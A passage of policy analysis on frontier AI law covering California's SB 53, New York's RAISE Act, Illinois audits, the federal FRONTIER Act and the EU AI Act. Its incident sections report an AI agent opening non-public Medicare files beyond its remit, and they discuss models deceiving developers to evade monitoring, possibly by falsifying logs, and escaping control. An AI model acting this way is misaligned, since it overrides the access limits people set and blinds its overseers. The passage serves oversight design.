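| Whistleblowers | May not retaliate | May not retaliate, and must provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty under SB 53 | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

As the last row shows, SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to report accidents but provides no fine if they fail to do so.

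Computing power is a convenient threshold because a company can estimate it before training begins, but it only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is. A rival that trained an equally capable model with 9 × 10^25 operations would have no obligations to the state. Bommasani and colleagues had noted that the computing power needed for a given level of performance was falling, and advised lawmakers to plan for changing the thresholds. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

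### What counts as a catastrophe

Most of these duties concern catastrophic risk, and the definition has two parts. One is size. A single incident must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. (A fall in a company's share price does not count.) The other part is how the harm comes about. The model must do at least one of three things:

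1. give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
3. evade the control of its developer or user.

The second part excludes more than a reader might expect. Suppose a stranger uses Tern to stop a city's pumps and 60 people die. The harm fits the definition if Tern planned and ran the attack by itself, but apparently not if the stranger directed every step, because a human then supervised the cyberattack, even though that human was a criminal. Biased decisions, job losses and most everyday fraud are also outside the definition. The legislature named a short list of risks that leaves out most of those the International AI Safety Report covers.

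### What developers must publish and report

A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including the thresholds at which it treats a capability as dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risks of models it uses only internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's approval.

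Developers used to publish such frameworks voluntarily, but now a large developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law. This gives Tern's developer a reason to keep its promises, but also a reason to promise less. SB 53 does not set a maximum level of risk, so a framework that tolerates working attacks in 10 percent of attempts is as lawful as one that tolerates them in 5 percent. A company that promises to consider outside testing also runs less legal risk than one that guarantees it before every launch.

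A July 2025 draft would have required an annual outside audit, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the delay would give the auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped the audit. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

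For accidents, the central term is "critical safety incident", which covers four situations:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

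A developer must report any of these to the California Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can file reports too, but OES has to review only those from developers. The first three situations all require actual harm, so developers have to report a near miss only if it involves deception.

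### Employees who speak up

A developer's framework doesn't show whether managers follow it, so SB 53 also protects some of the people who could report that they don't. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, or use a contract to prevent such a report. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must meet a high standard of proof, clear and convincing evidence, to show that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

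SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. An engineer who trains Tern and happens to see a manager alter a test result may fall outside the definition. California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports a violation of SB 53, but her protection is less secure if she reports a danger that breaks no rule.

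The list of protected recipients also omits journalists and outside evaluators. SB 53's new protection therefore does not cover a conversation with an evaluator, even one the company invited in. Two of the employees OpenAI dismissed in October blame that kind of contact for losing their jobs.

### Who sets the limits and who can fine

The legislature named the risks in general terms, and each developer decides which specific forms of them to look for. The developer also sets the limits in its own framework and does most of the checking. The Office of Emergency Services (OES) reads what developers submit, and employees can report concerns. Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, and a court sets the amount based on the severity of the violation.

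The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size. In the earlier example of two developers deciding whether to launch or delay, delay became the cheaper choice only when the fine exceeded $200 million, which would take more than 200 violations under SB 53. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because filing a report costs far less than postponing a launch, and a fine would also bring bad publicity. The penalty may well be enough to make companies submit their paperwork, but it is unlikely to make them follow a framework that requires them to stop.

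### Would California have heard about the Medicare incident?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in September. Suppose the portal had belonged to Medi-Cal, California's health programme for people on low incomes, and the agent had run on a model above the computing threshold. OpenAI is a large frontier developer, so the question is whether the event would count as a critical safety incident.

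| Situation in the law | Does it fit? |
|---|---|
| Access to model weights, with death or injury | No. The files belonged to the portal, and nobody took the model. |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No. The agent's conduct might count as an unsupervised cyberattack, but opening files does not injure 50 people or destroy $1 billion in property. |
| Loss of control, with death or injury | No. The agent may have been out of control, but nobody was hurt. |
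| Deception of the developer | Possibly, if the agent misled OpenAI to get around its monitoring and this demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. |

Only the fourth situation could plausibly apply. An agent that exploits weak security has not deceived its developer by doing so, but it may have if it falsifies its own log to hide the access. Even then, someone at OpenAI would be the first to judge whether the deception demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. On the facts given here, SB 53 most likely would not have required a report. The definitions don't mention where an incident takes place, so the same reasoning arguably applies to the real event in Australia.

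If the agent did deceive OpenAI in the required way, the report would be due within 15 days of the discovery. That would be 16 August if the discovery was on 1 August, and 15 September if it was on 31 August. A notice sent in September could therefore have been on time or more than six weeks late. The 24-hour rule would not apply, since nobody was in imminent physical danger.

The weeks between the incident and its discovery would not count towards the deadline. This is a flaw in the design, because a developer that monitors its agents poorly gets a later deadline than one that monitors them well. SB 53 would penalise the poor monitoring only if the developer had promised in its framework to do better.

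CalMatters reports that advocates of tighter regulation want a lower threshold for reporting, so that the law covers more incidents like the hackings of 2026. In September Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Agents make many small mistakes, so a threshold set too low could bring OES more reports than it can handle. One workable test would be whether a model entered an outside organisation's system without permission. That would cover the Medicare files and Hugging Face incidents, and nobody would have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe first.

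### The first year

SB 53's first-year results are hard to judge, largely because the law keeps so much of the evidence confidential. Frameworks are public, but the legislature noted in 2025 that the major developers were already publishing them, so their existence in 2026 is weak evidence that the law changed anything beyond their legal status.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, as are the summaries about internal use and the reports from covered employees. OES must produce an anonymised summary of incidents every year, starting in January 2027. Until the first one appears, outsiders can't tell how many reports the office has received. Some secrecy is justified because a report might describe a weakness that others could exploit. But a count of reports would reveal little and would help show whether the threshold is too high.

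The state's best-known enforcement action of the year relies on law older than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November, alleging a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) adds that the 31-page filing alleges misleading statements to consumers. These claims do not require the state to show that the attack injured anyone or came close to a catastrophe. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That may be true, but it could equally justify suing more companies.

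In November the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice. *Trust but Verify* calls the law a critical first step and identifies three gaps. California needs to build more capacity to evaluate models and assess companies' claims, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the research that produces its successors. The first gap is probably the most urgent, since the state can't verify much without people who can test frontier models.

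Such people are scarce, and companies and governments compete for them. Of those who worked on the Carnegie report, Michael Chen has since joined OES, the office that receives the incident reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had also co-led the governor's working group, has moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, has moved to OpenAI. These moves show how easily a regulator and the companies it regulates can end up drawing on the same small group of people. They are not evidence of bias in the report, because all three finished their work on it before changing jobs.

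### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's model with stricter terms. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. The shorter deadline helps only with events that count as incidents, so it would not by itself have brought the Medicare case to the state's attention.

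CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. The legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws don't think these laws are sufficient. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in September they asked the leading companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent verification, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

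### Only what the company measures

The main objection to SB 53 is that the state sees only what a developer chooses to measure. If weak tests of Tern produce a figure of 3 percent instead of 7, the developer must publish a summary of that result, and the summary will be accurate. If the developer never tests Tern on pumps, it has no result to publish. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements, but it exempts those that are reasonable and made in good faith, and it gives no official the power to order a better test.

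Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement must rely on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intentions", but that managing catastrophic risk requires verified compliance.

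Defenders reply that disclosure builds the evidence later rules will need. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* points out that the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, so legislators who set technical limits now would be guessing. Reports about real systems would let them base limits on demonstrated risks.

The reply works fairly well for frameworks. They are public, so readers can compare them, and if one developer tests for attacks on waterworks while four others don't, somebody can ask the four why. It works much less well for incidents. Catastrophes are hopefully rare, and most of what there is to learn will come from smaller failures, which developers don't have to report. The law is meant to gather evidence, so it should not exclude most of it.

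Developers also know less than "trust but verify" assumes, and even an honest company can disclose only what it has noticed. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulation normally relies on a company being able to foresee and control the risks it creates, that autonomous systems weaken both abilities, and that supervision after the event becomes ineffective. The paper mostly examines British and European rules for businesses that use AI, such as banks and online platforms, so its argument applies only partly to developers. But it fits the Medicare incident, which OpenAI did not learn about until August.

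California's government now seems to accept much of the objection. On 18 November it published recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would have to report more kinds of incident, and the state could order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of recursive self-improvement. The proposals bring back the outside checks and the kill switch that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and most of them would need new legislation.

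The evidence that changed minds in 2026 does not seem to have come from SB 53, though defenders of disclosure could count it as a success that the state gathered evidence before proposing stricter rules. Hugging Face announced the July break-in five days before OpenAI did, and much of the rest of the evidence came from companies' voluntary statements.

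## Independent auditors in Illinois, California and the FRONTIER Act

Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring outside checks on what developers say about themselves. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. From 2028, it will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In September, California enacted two laws about AI auditors, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would set up a national system. Under both the Illinois law and the federal bill, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Experience with pollution and financial audits suggests that this arrangement can make audits unreliable.

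### What an audit examines

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the auditor two jobs, verifying particular claims, such as how much computing power went into training a model, and evaluating the developer's systems and practices against a standard. Both require information that the company doesn't publish, so an outsider's test of a finished model is more limited than an audit.

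The audit would cover four categories of risk. The first is misuse, such as a criminal using Tern to attack a water utility. The second is unintended behaviour, such as Tern breaking a customer's system while trying to repair it. The third is information security, including theft of the model. The fourth is what Brundage and colleagues call emergent social phenomena, such as addiction to AI. Their list is broader than California's definition of catastrophic risk, which leaves out harms that build up gradually over many users.

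They also want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computers and how its managers make decisions. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, an auditor who had examined only the models on sale would have missed both the internal research model behind most of the attack and OpenAI's decision to restart the tests.

Audit results go out of date quickly because developers keep changing their models. A clean report on Tern in March may be wrong by May if the developer retrains it in April. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to expire when those assumptions stop being true. A new release or a serious accident would trigger a fresh review.

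Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that already assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Such organisations would probably gain from a law that required audits, which is a reason to be a little wary of the paper's case for relying on private auditors, but much less wary of its account of what a good audit involves.

### How much the auditor takes on trust

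Two auditors can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much an auditor accepted on the company's word. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At the highest level, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company.

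Suppose Tern's developer claims that its model weights are secure. An audit of that claim might look roughly like this at each level.

| Level | What the auditor might do | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the security policy, question the security team and test the defences it points out | Staff may ignore the policy |
| 2 | Obtain access logs and internal records, and choose which employees to interview | The logs may not cover every copy of the weights |
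| 3 | Search every system and data centre that could hold a copy | The company may have staged some of the evidence |
| 4 | Look for deliberate concealment, for example by independently accounting for all the company's computers | The company may change something after the audit |

Suppose the policy allows 40 employees to copy the weights. At level 1, the auditor confirms that the policy sets the limit at 40. At level 2, the auditor checks the logs and finds that 52 people have access, because nobody closed the accounts of 12 contractors when their project ended. At level 3, the auditor searches further and finds an old backup that the logs never covered. Only a level 4 audit could establish whether somebody had hidden the backup on purpose. A level 1 auditor could honestly report finding no problem, and a reader who didn't know the audit's level wouldn't know how little the auditor had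 checked.

Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the best current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so audits cannot yet catch every developer determined to deceive.

Deeper audits require access to more secrets, such as training records, the allocation of computing power and the inner workings of models. Developers can reasonably worry about leaks. To reduce the risk, they can adopt a practice from other industries and show the most sensitive material only on company premises, to part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

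### Illinois and the developer's own promises

SB 315 applies to frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, the same threshold as California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its safety framework and audit requirements start a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls SB 315 the first US law to require annual independent compliance audits.

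These audits cover only compliance, so an auditor checks whether a company follows its rules, which are largely the ones it wrote in its own framework. An auditor would catch a company that breaks its commitments but would miss one whose commitments are too weak, which is the same gap that California's disclosure law leaves.

The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report and send copies to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026). A bad finding will therefore reach a prosecutor, which an embedded evaluator usually can't count on. The developer must also keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years, which lets an investigator later compare it with the public version.

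### California's laws on auditors

California has new laws on independent verification bodies (SB 813) and a registry of AI auditors (AB 1405). The 2025 draft of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits brought by injured people. The 2025 draft of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would have published their details and accepted complaints about misconduct. Legislators often rewrite bills before passing them, so these drafts are a poor guide to current legal duties.

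A registry makes it easier to find out who carried out an audit and whether anyone has complained about them, but incompetent firms can usually register too. Certification can set stricter requirements. However, if it also protects developers in court, they have a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, so the state has to make sure that no certifier is too lenient.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

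Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced their bill on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would place some duties on every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including a public report on each new model and reports of serious incidents. Two groups would have further duties:

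- A large developer is one that, over the past three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would need a safety framework and an annual audit.
- A very large developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department.

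A developer has to meet both the revenue and the spending test, so a company that had spent $20 billion on a model and sold almost nothing would be in neither group, however dangerous the model was. The official in charge could also raise the thresholds but not lower them, which is odd when the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps falling.

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, large developers | FRONTIER Act, very large developers |
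|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer, but neither may have a financial interest in the other | The developer, from a list of licensed verifiers |
| Who pays? | The developer | The developer, and the fee may not depend on the result | The developer, under conflict-of-interest rules that Commerce would write |
| What is the question? | Does the developer comply? | Does the developer follow its own framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
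| What follows a bad finding? | The report goes to the attorney general | Possible fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the framework | The developer must answer within 14 days, and the verifier then judges the answer |
| Who sees the report? | State officials receive copies and the public gets a redacted version | Commerce gets the full text and the public a redacted version | Commerce gets the full text at the same time as the developer, and the public a redacted version |

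Very large developers would have the annual audit as well. Their verifier would report at least every six months, and within seven days if new information overturned an earlier conclusion. The verifier would send the report to the government and the developer at the same time, which is sensible because the company can't persuade the verifier to soften the text before an official has read it.

The verifier would have to decide whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as safeguards adequate to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is a judgement about acceptability as well as a technical question. The developer would choose its verifier, and the same model could pass with one that gives a lot of weight to the repairs utilities make with Tern and fail with one that gives them very little.

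Commerce would have some control over this because it would approve each verifier's methods before granting a licence. The arrangement resembles the licensed private regulators that Hadfield and Clark proposed, and it too depends on how strict the licensing is.

### A test of auditors in Gujarat

Economists have studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat to test whether auditors can stay honest when the company they examine pays them. The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to have an environmental audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

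Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. They left about half of them under the existing system. For the other 233, chosen at random, they changed how the auditors worked:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant had no choice.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
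3. Independent engineers revisited some of the plants and repeated the measurements, a procedure called a back-check.
4. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Back-checks showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that the auditors were writing down whatever number would let the plant pass. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

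The experiment is strong evidence that the auditor's incentives matter, because the researchers chose at random which plants got the new system. But they introduced several reforms together, so the main comparison can't show how much each one contributed. A legislator who adopted only the fixed fee, for example, could not assume it would produce the same results.

### What accountants learned from Enron

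One well-known failure of financial auditing involved Enron, an American energy company that hid large debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting and other services, so Andersen would have risked more than its audit fee by disputing the accounts.

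Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and required the lead partner on an audit to step down from that role after five years. It also put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the act limited the conflict of interest without removing it.

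Brundage and colleagues want a similar body to oversee AI auditors, with power to withdraw their accreditation. They also recommend standard contracts that make it harder to shop around for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. The FRONTIER Act puts Commerce in charge of licensing and requires an annual report to Congress on whether the verifiers are really independent, but it leaves most of the details to regulation and sets no waiting period.

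The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, because a single catastrophe could bankrupt a small non-profit and few organisations would accept the work without protection. But fear of lawsuits helps keep auditors careful, and the bill would remove nearly all of it.

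The main remaining penalty for a verifier is losing its licence. Commerce would have to revoke the licence if a model the verifier had approved turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This threat would encourage verifiers to protect themselves by reporting every conceivable weakness, while their wish to keep a paying client would encourage them to report fewer. Both incentives would distort the report, and it is hard to predict which would be stronger.

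### Few auditors and few clients

Auditors of frontier AI have far fewer potential clients than auditors of Gujarat factories or listed companies, which makes the conflict of interest worse. An auditor with three developers paying equal fees would lose a third of its income if one left, while an auditor with 30 factories paying equal fees would lose only about 3 percent.

A small market also makes the central pool easier to set up. If eight developers each needed a $5 million audit, the pool would need $40 million a year. A levy on the developers could raise that, which is a small sum for companies with billions in revenue.

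Random assignment is harder because a developer would have to show its most valuable secrets to a firm it hadn't chosen, and there may be only four firms able to do the work. If two of them also sold consulting to Tern's developer, the lottery would be between the other two. Even so, random assignment would prevent the developer from rewarding the more lenient firm with next year's contract. A government official could also choose the auditor, but would then need protection from lobbying.

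Back-checks should work well for some parts of an audit. Just as an engineer can measure the same chimney twice, a second team can use a stored copy of Tern to repeat the 200 attempts to attack a waterworks. If the first auditor reported 3 working attacks and the second team found 14, luck would be unlikely to explain the difference. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings, but it doesn't require random checks. Adding them would be a cheap improvement because auditors would know, as they did in Gujarat, that someone might check their work.

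Judgements about people are much harder to repeat. If one auditor says that managers listen to the safety team and another says they don't, each may be right about the staff they interviewed. Eight developers are also too few for a convincing trial, so regulators will have to use evidence from other industries, which may not transfer perfectly.

### When a developer ignores the auditor

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties non-profit in Washington, published a critical paper on third-party assessment in September. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote it and used to lead Meta's strategy for responsible AI, said that month that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

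The text of the FRONTIER Act largely supports her view. A very large developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier then says whether that is adequate. A developer that failed to respond, or lied in its report to the government, could be fined up to $1 million a day. But the bill provides no fine for an honest response that the verifier considers inadequate. Commerce might be able to close this gap by regulation. The Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but many serious weaknesses would not meet that standard.

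The bill is stricter with a developer that breaks its own framework, and a fine of $1 million a day could change a company's decision. In the earlier example of Tern's developer and its rival, launching was cheaper for each company than a three-month delay, whatever the other did. Suppose launching immediately would now break both companies' frameworks and cost each the maximum fine for 90 days, $90 million.

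| | Rival delays | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| Developer delays | 100 | 500 |
| Developer launches | 140 | 390 |

The figures are the developer's costs in millions of dollars. With the fine, the developer does better to delay if its rival delays, but still does better to launch if its rival launches. The fine therefore helps only if each company expects the other to wait. Audits could help, because a published report would give each company some evidence about the other's behaviour. A developer could also avoid the fine by writing a weaker framework, so the separate check on whether the framework is good enough matters.

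### Capture, moats and everyday harms

CDT also warns that the industry could capture its assessors. The experience in Gujarat suggests that this is likely if companies choose and pay them. The FRONTIER Act bans financial interests between a large developer and its auditor and makes verifiers disclose where their money comes from, but it doesn't prevent a developer from replacing a strict verifier with another licensed one.

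CDT's warning about "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies by burdening their rivals, is less convincing for this bill. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said in July that it covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's thresholds support this claim. The smallest audited company would have spent $1 billion over three years. If an annual audit cost $5 million, three audits would come to 1.5 percent of that spending. For a company that had spent $50 billion, the share would be 0.03 percent. The burden is heavier for the smaller company, but it is unlikely to determine who can compete. OpenAI supports the bill, which suggests at least that it expects to manage the costs.

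The third complaint is that industry proposals concentrate on catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. This is true of the FRONTIER Act, which sets the same minimum for a catastrophe as California's law. The sponsors can answer that the bill leaves states free to enforce civil rights and consumer law against the businesses that use AI. That answer works for a biased hiring tool, where there is an employer to sue, but less well if the bias comes from the model itself and only an auditor inside the developer could find the cause.

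A wider audit would be harder to staff. Someone who knows how to test for biological weapons may know little about employment discrimination, and there are too few specialists in either subject. It would probably be better to let separate teams use the same access arrangements than to ask one auditor to cover everything. Brundage and colleagues allow for this by suggesting that auditors subcontract or work in groups when one organisation lacks the expertise.

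### One national rule or a federal floor

Congress also has to decide whether federal law should displace the state laws. This question, known as pre-emption, has caused more argument than any detail of the audits. In June, Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the provision, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

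The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, covers a narrower subject but has no time limit. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States could still apply general laws, regulate the businesses that use AI, protect children and decide what their own agencies buy. Whistleblower protection is not among the three areas, so California's rules on it would probably survive.

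If "new" in the ban means new compared with federal law, Illinois could not enforce its audits, and California and New York would lose most of their frontier laws. If it means created after the federal law passes, the existing laws might stay in force. The ban covers enforcing such rules as well as adopting them, which suggests the first reading, but a court would have to decide.

The timing could also leave a gap between state and federal audits. If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027, Illinois might immediately lose its power to require audits, because the section on state laws has no delayed start. Large developers would have until 1 July 2028 to hire an auditor under the federal law, six months after the Illinois audits were due to begin. The duty to use licensed verifiers would probably start later still, since very large developers would have at least a year after Commerce licensed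 the first one. If Commerce never licensed any, that duty would never begin.

The sponsors argue that a single rule would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that inconsistent rules are especially costly for smaller businesses, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The association's chief economist has estimated that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, of which $561 billion is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of what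 Congress would save by pre-empting a few audit requirements.

The patchwork argument is currently weak for frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises companies on such rules, considers the California, New York and Illinois laws similar enough to form a de facto national standard. The small businesses Schruers worries about are also exempt from the laws' main duties. The better argument for a single rule is that good auditors are scarce. If ten states each demanded a separate audit under a different standard, the same few experts would spend much of their time repeating similar work. States could avoid this by accepting each other's audits, but they are not required to.

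Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, wants states to keep their power over matters such as children's safety and fraud, and would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Most of what the FRONTIER Act covers would then be a federal matter. But Fiefia also wrote a Utah bill, HB 286, that would have required safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers, and the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing such duties. The White House called his bill "unfixable" and it died in the state senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. His two positions are consistent if states should act until Congress does. His complaint that three years "is a lifetime in AI" applies even more strongly to a ban without an end date.

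On 19 November, Trahan proposed making the federal rule a minimum standard that would override weaker state protections but leave stronger ones in force. Her office released a section-by-section summary but not the full text. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally, which would give states less reason to go further.

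A federal floor keeps the states' power to respond to new dangers, but someone has to decide which law is more protective, a question that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) also raises. Sometimes the answer is clear. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident and counts a loss of control only if someone is hurt. The FRONTIER Act gives them 72 hours and doesn't require an injury, so California's rule is weaker on both points. But if a state required a report within 24 hours, and only when someone had been hurt, its deadline would be stricter than the federal one and its definition narrower. Courts might reach opposite results depending on whether they compared the laws as a whole or each provision separately. Until they had settled a few such cases, developers would face a patchwork of rules and a good deal of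 litigation. The final text could reduce this by specifying who makes the comparison and how.

The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and this probably improves the chances of a floor. President Trump would still have to sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to vote to override his veto.

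## A regulator advised by scientists under the EU AI Act

The European Union already has most of the powers that the FRONTIER Act would create. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand a developer's records, test its models, fine it and restrict the sale of a model. It does this through its AI Office. A panel of 60 scientists advises the office and can send it a formal warning, which the office must address within two weeks. But the Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, and it spent the first three months mostly asking questions.

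### How a model gets the "systemic risk" label

The AI Act of 2024 reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly those capable or widespread enough for their failures to harm people across the EU. Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, a model can get this label if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes high impact capabilities if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The criteria for the Commission's decision include the size of the training dataset and the number of registered users, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

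The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's. Tern's 1.1 × 10^26 operations are eleven times the EU threshold. The rival that stopped at 9 × 10^25, and so fell outside California's law, would also be well over the EU threshold.

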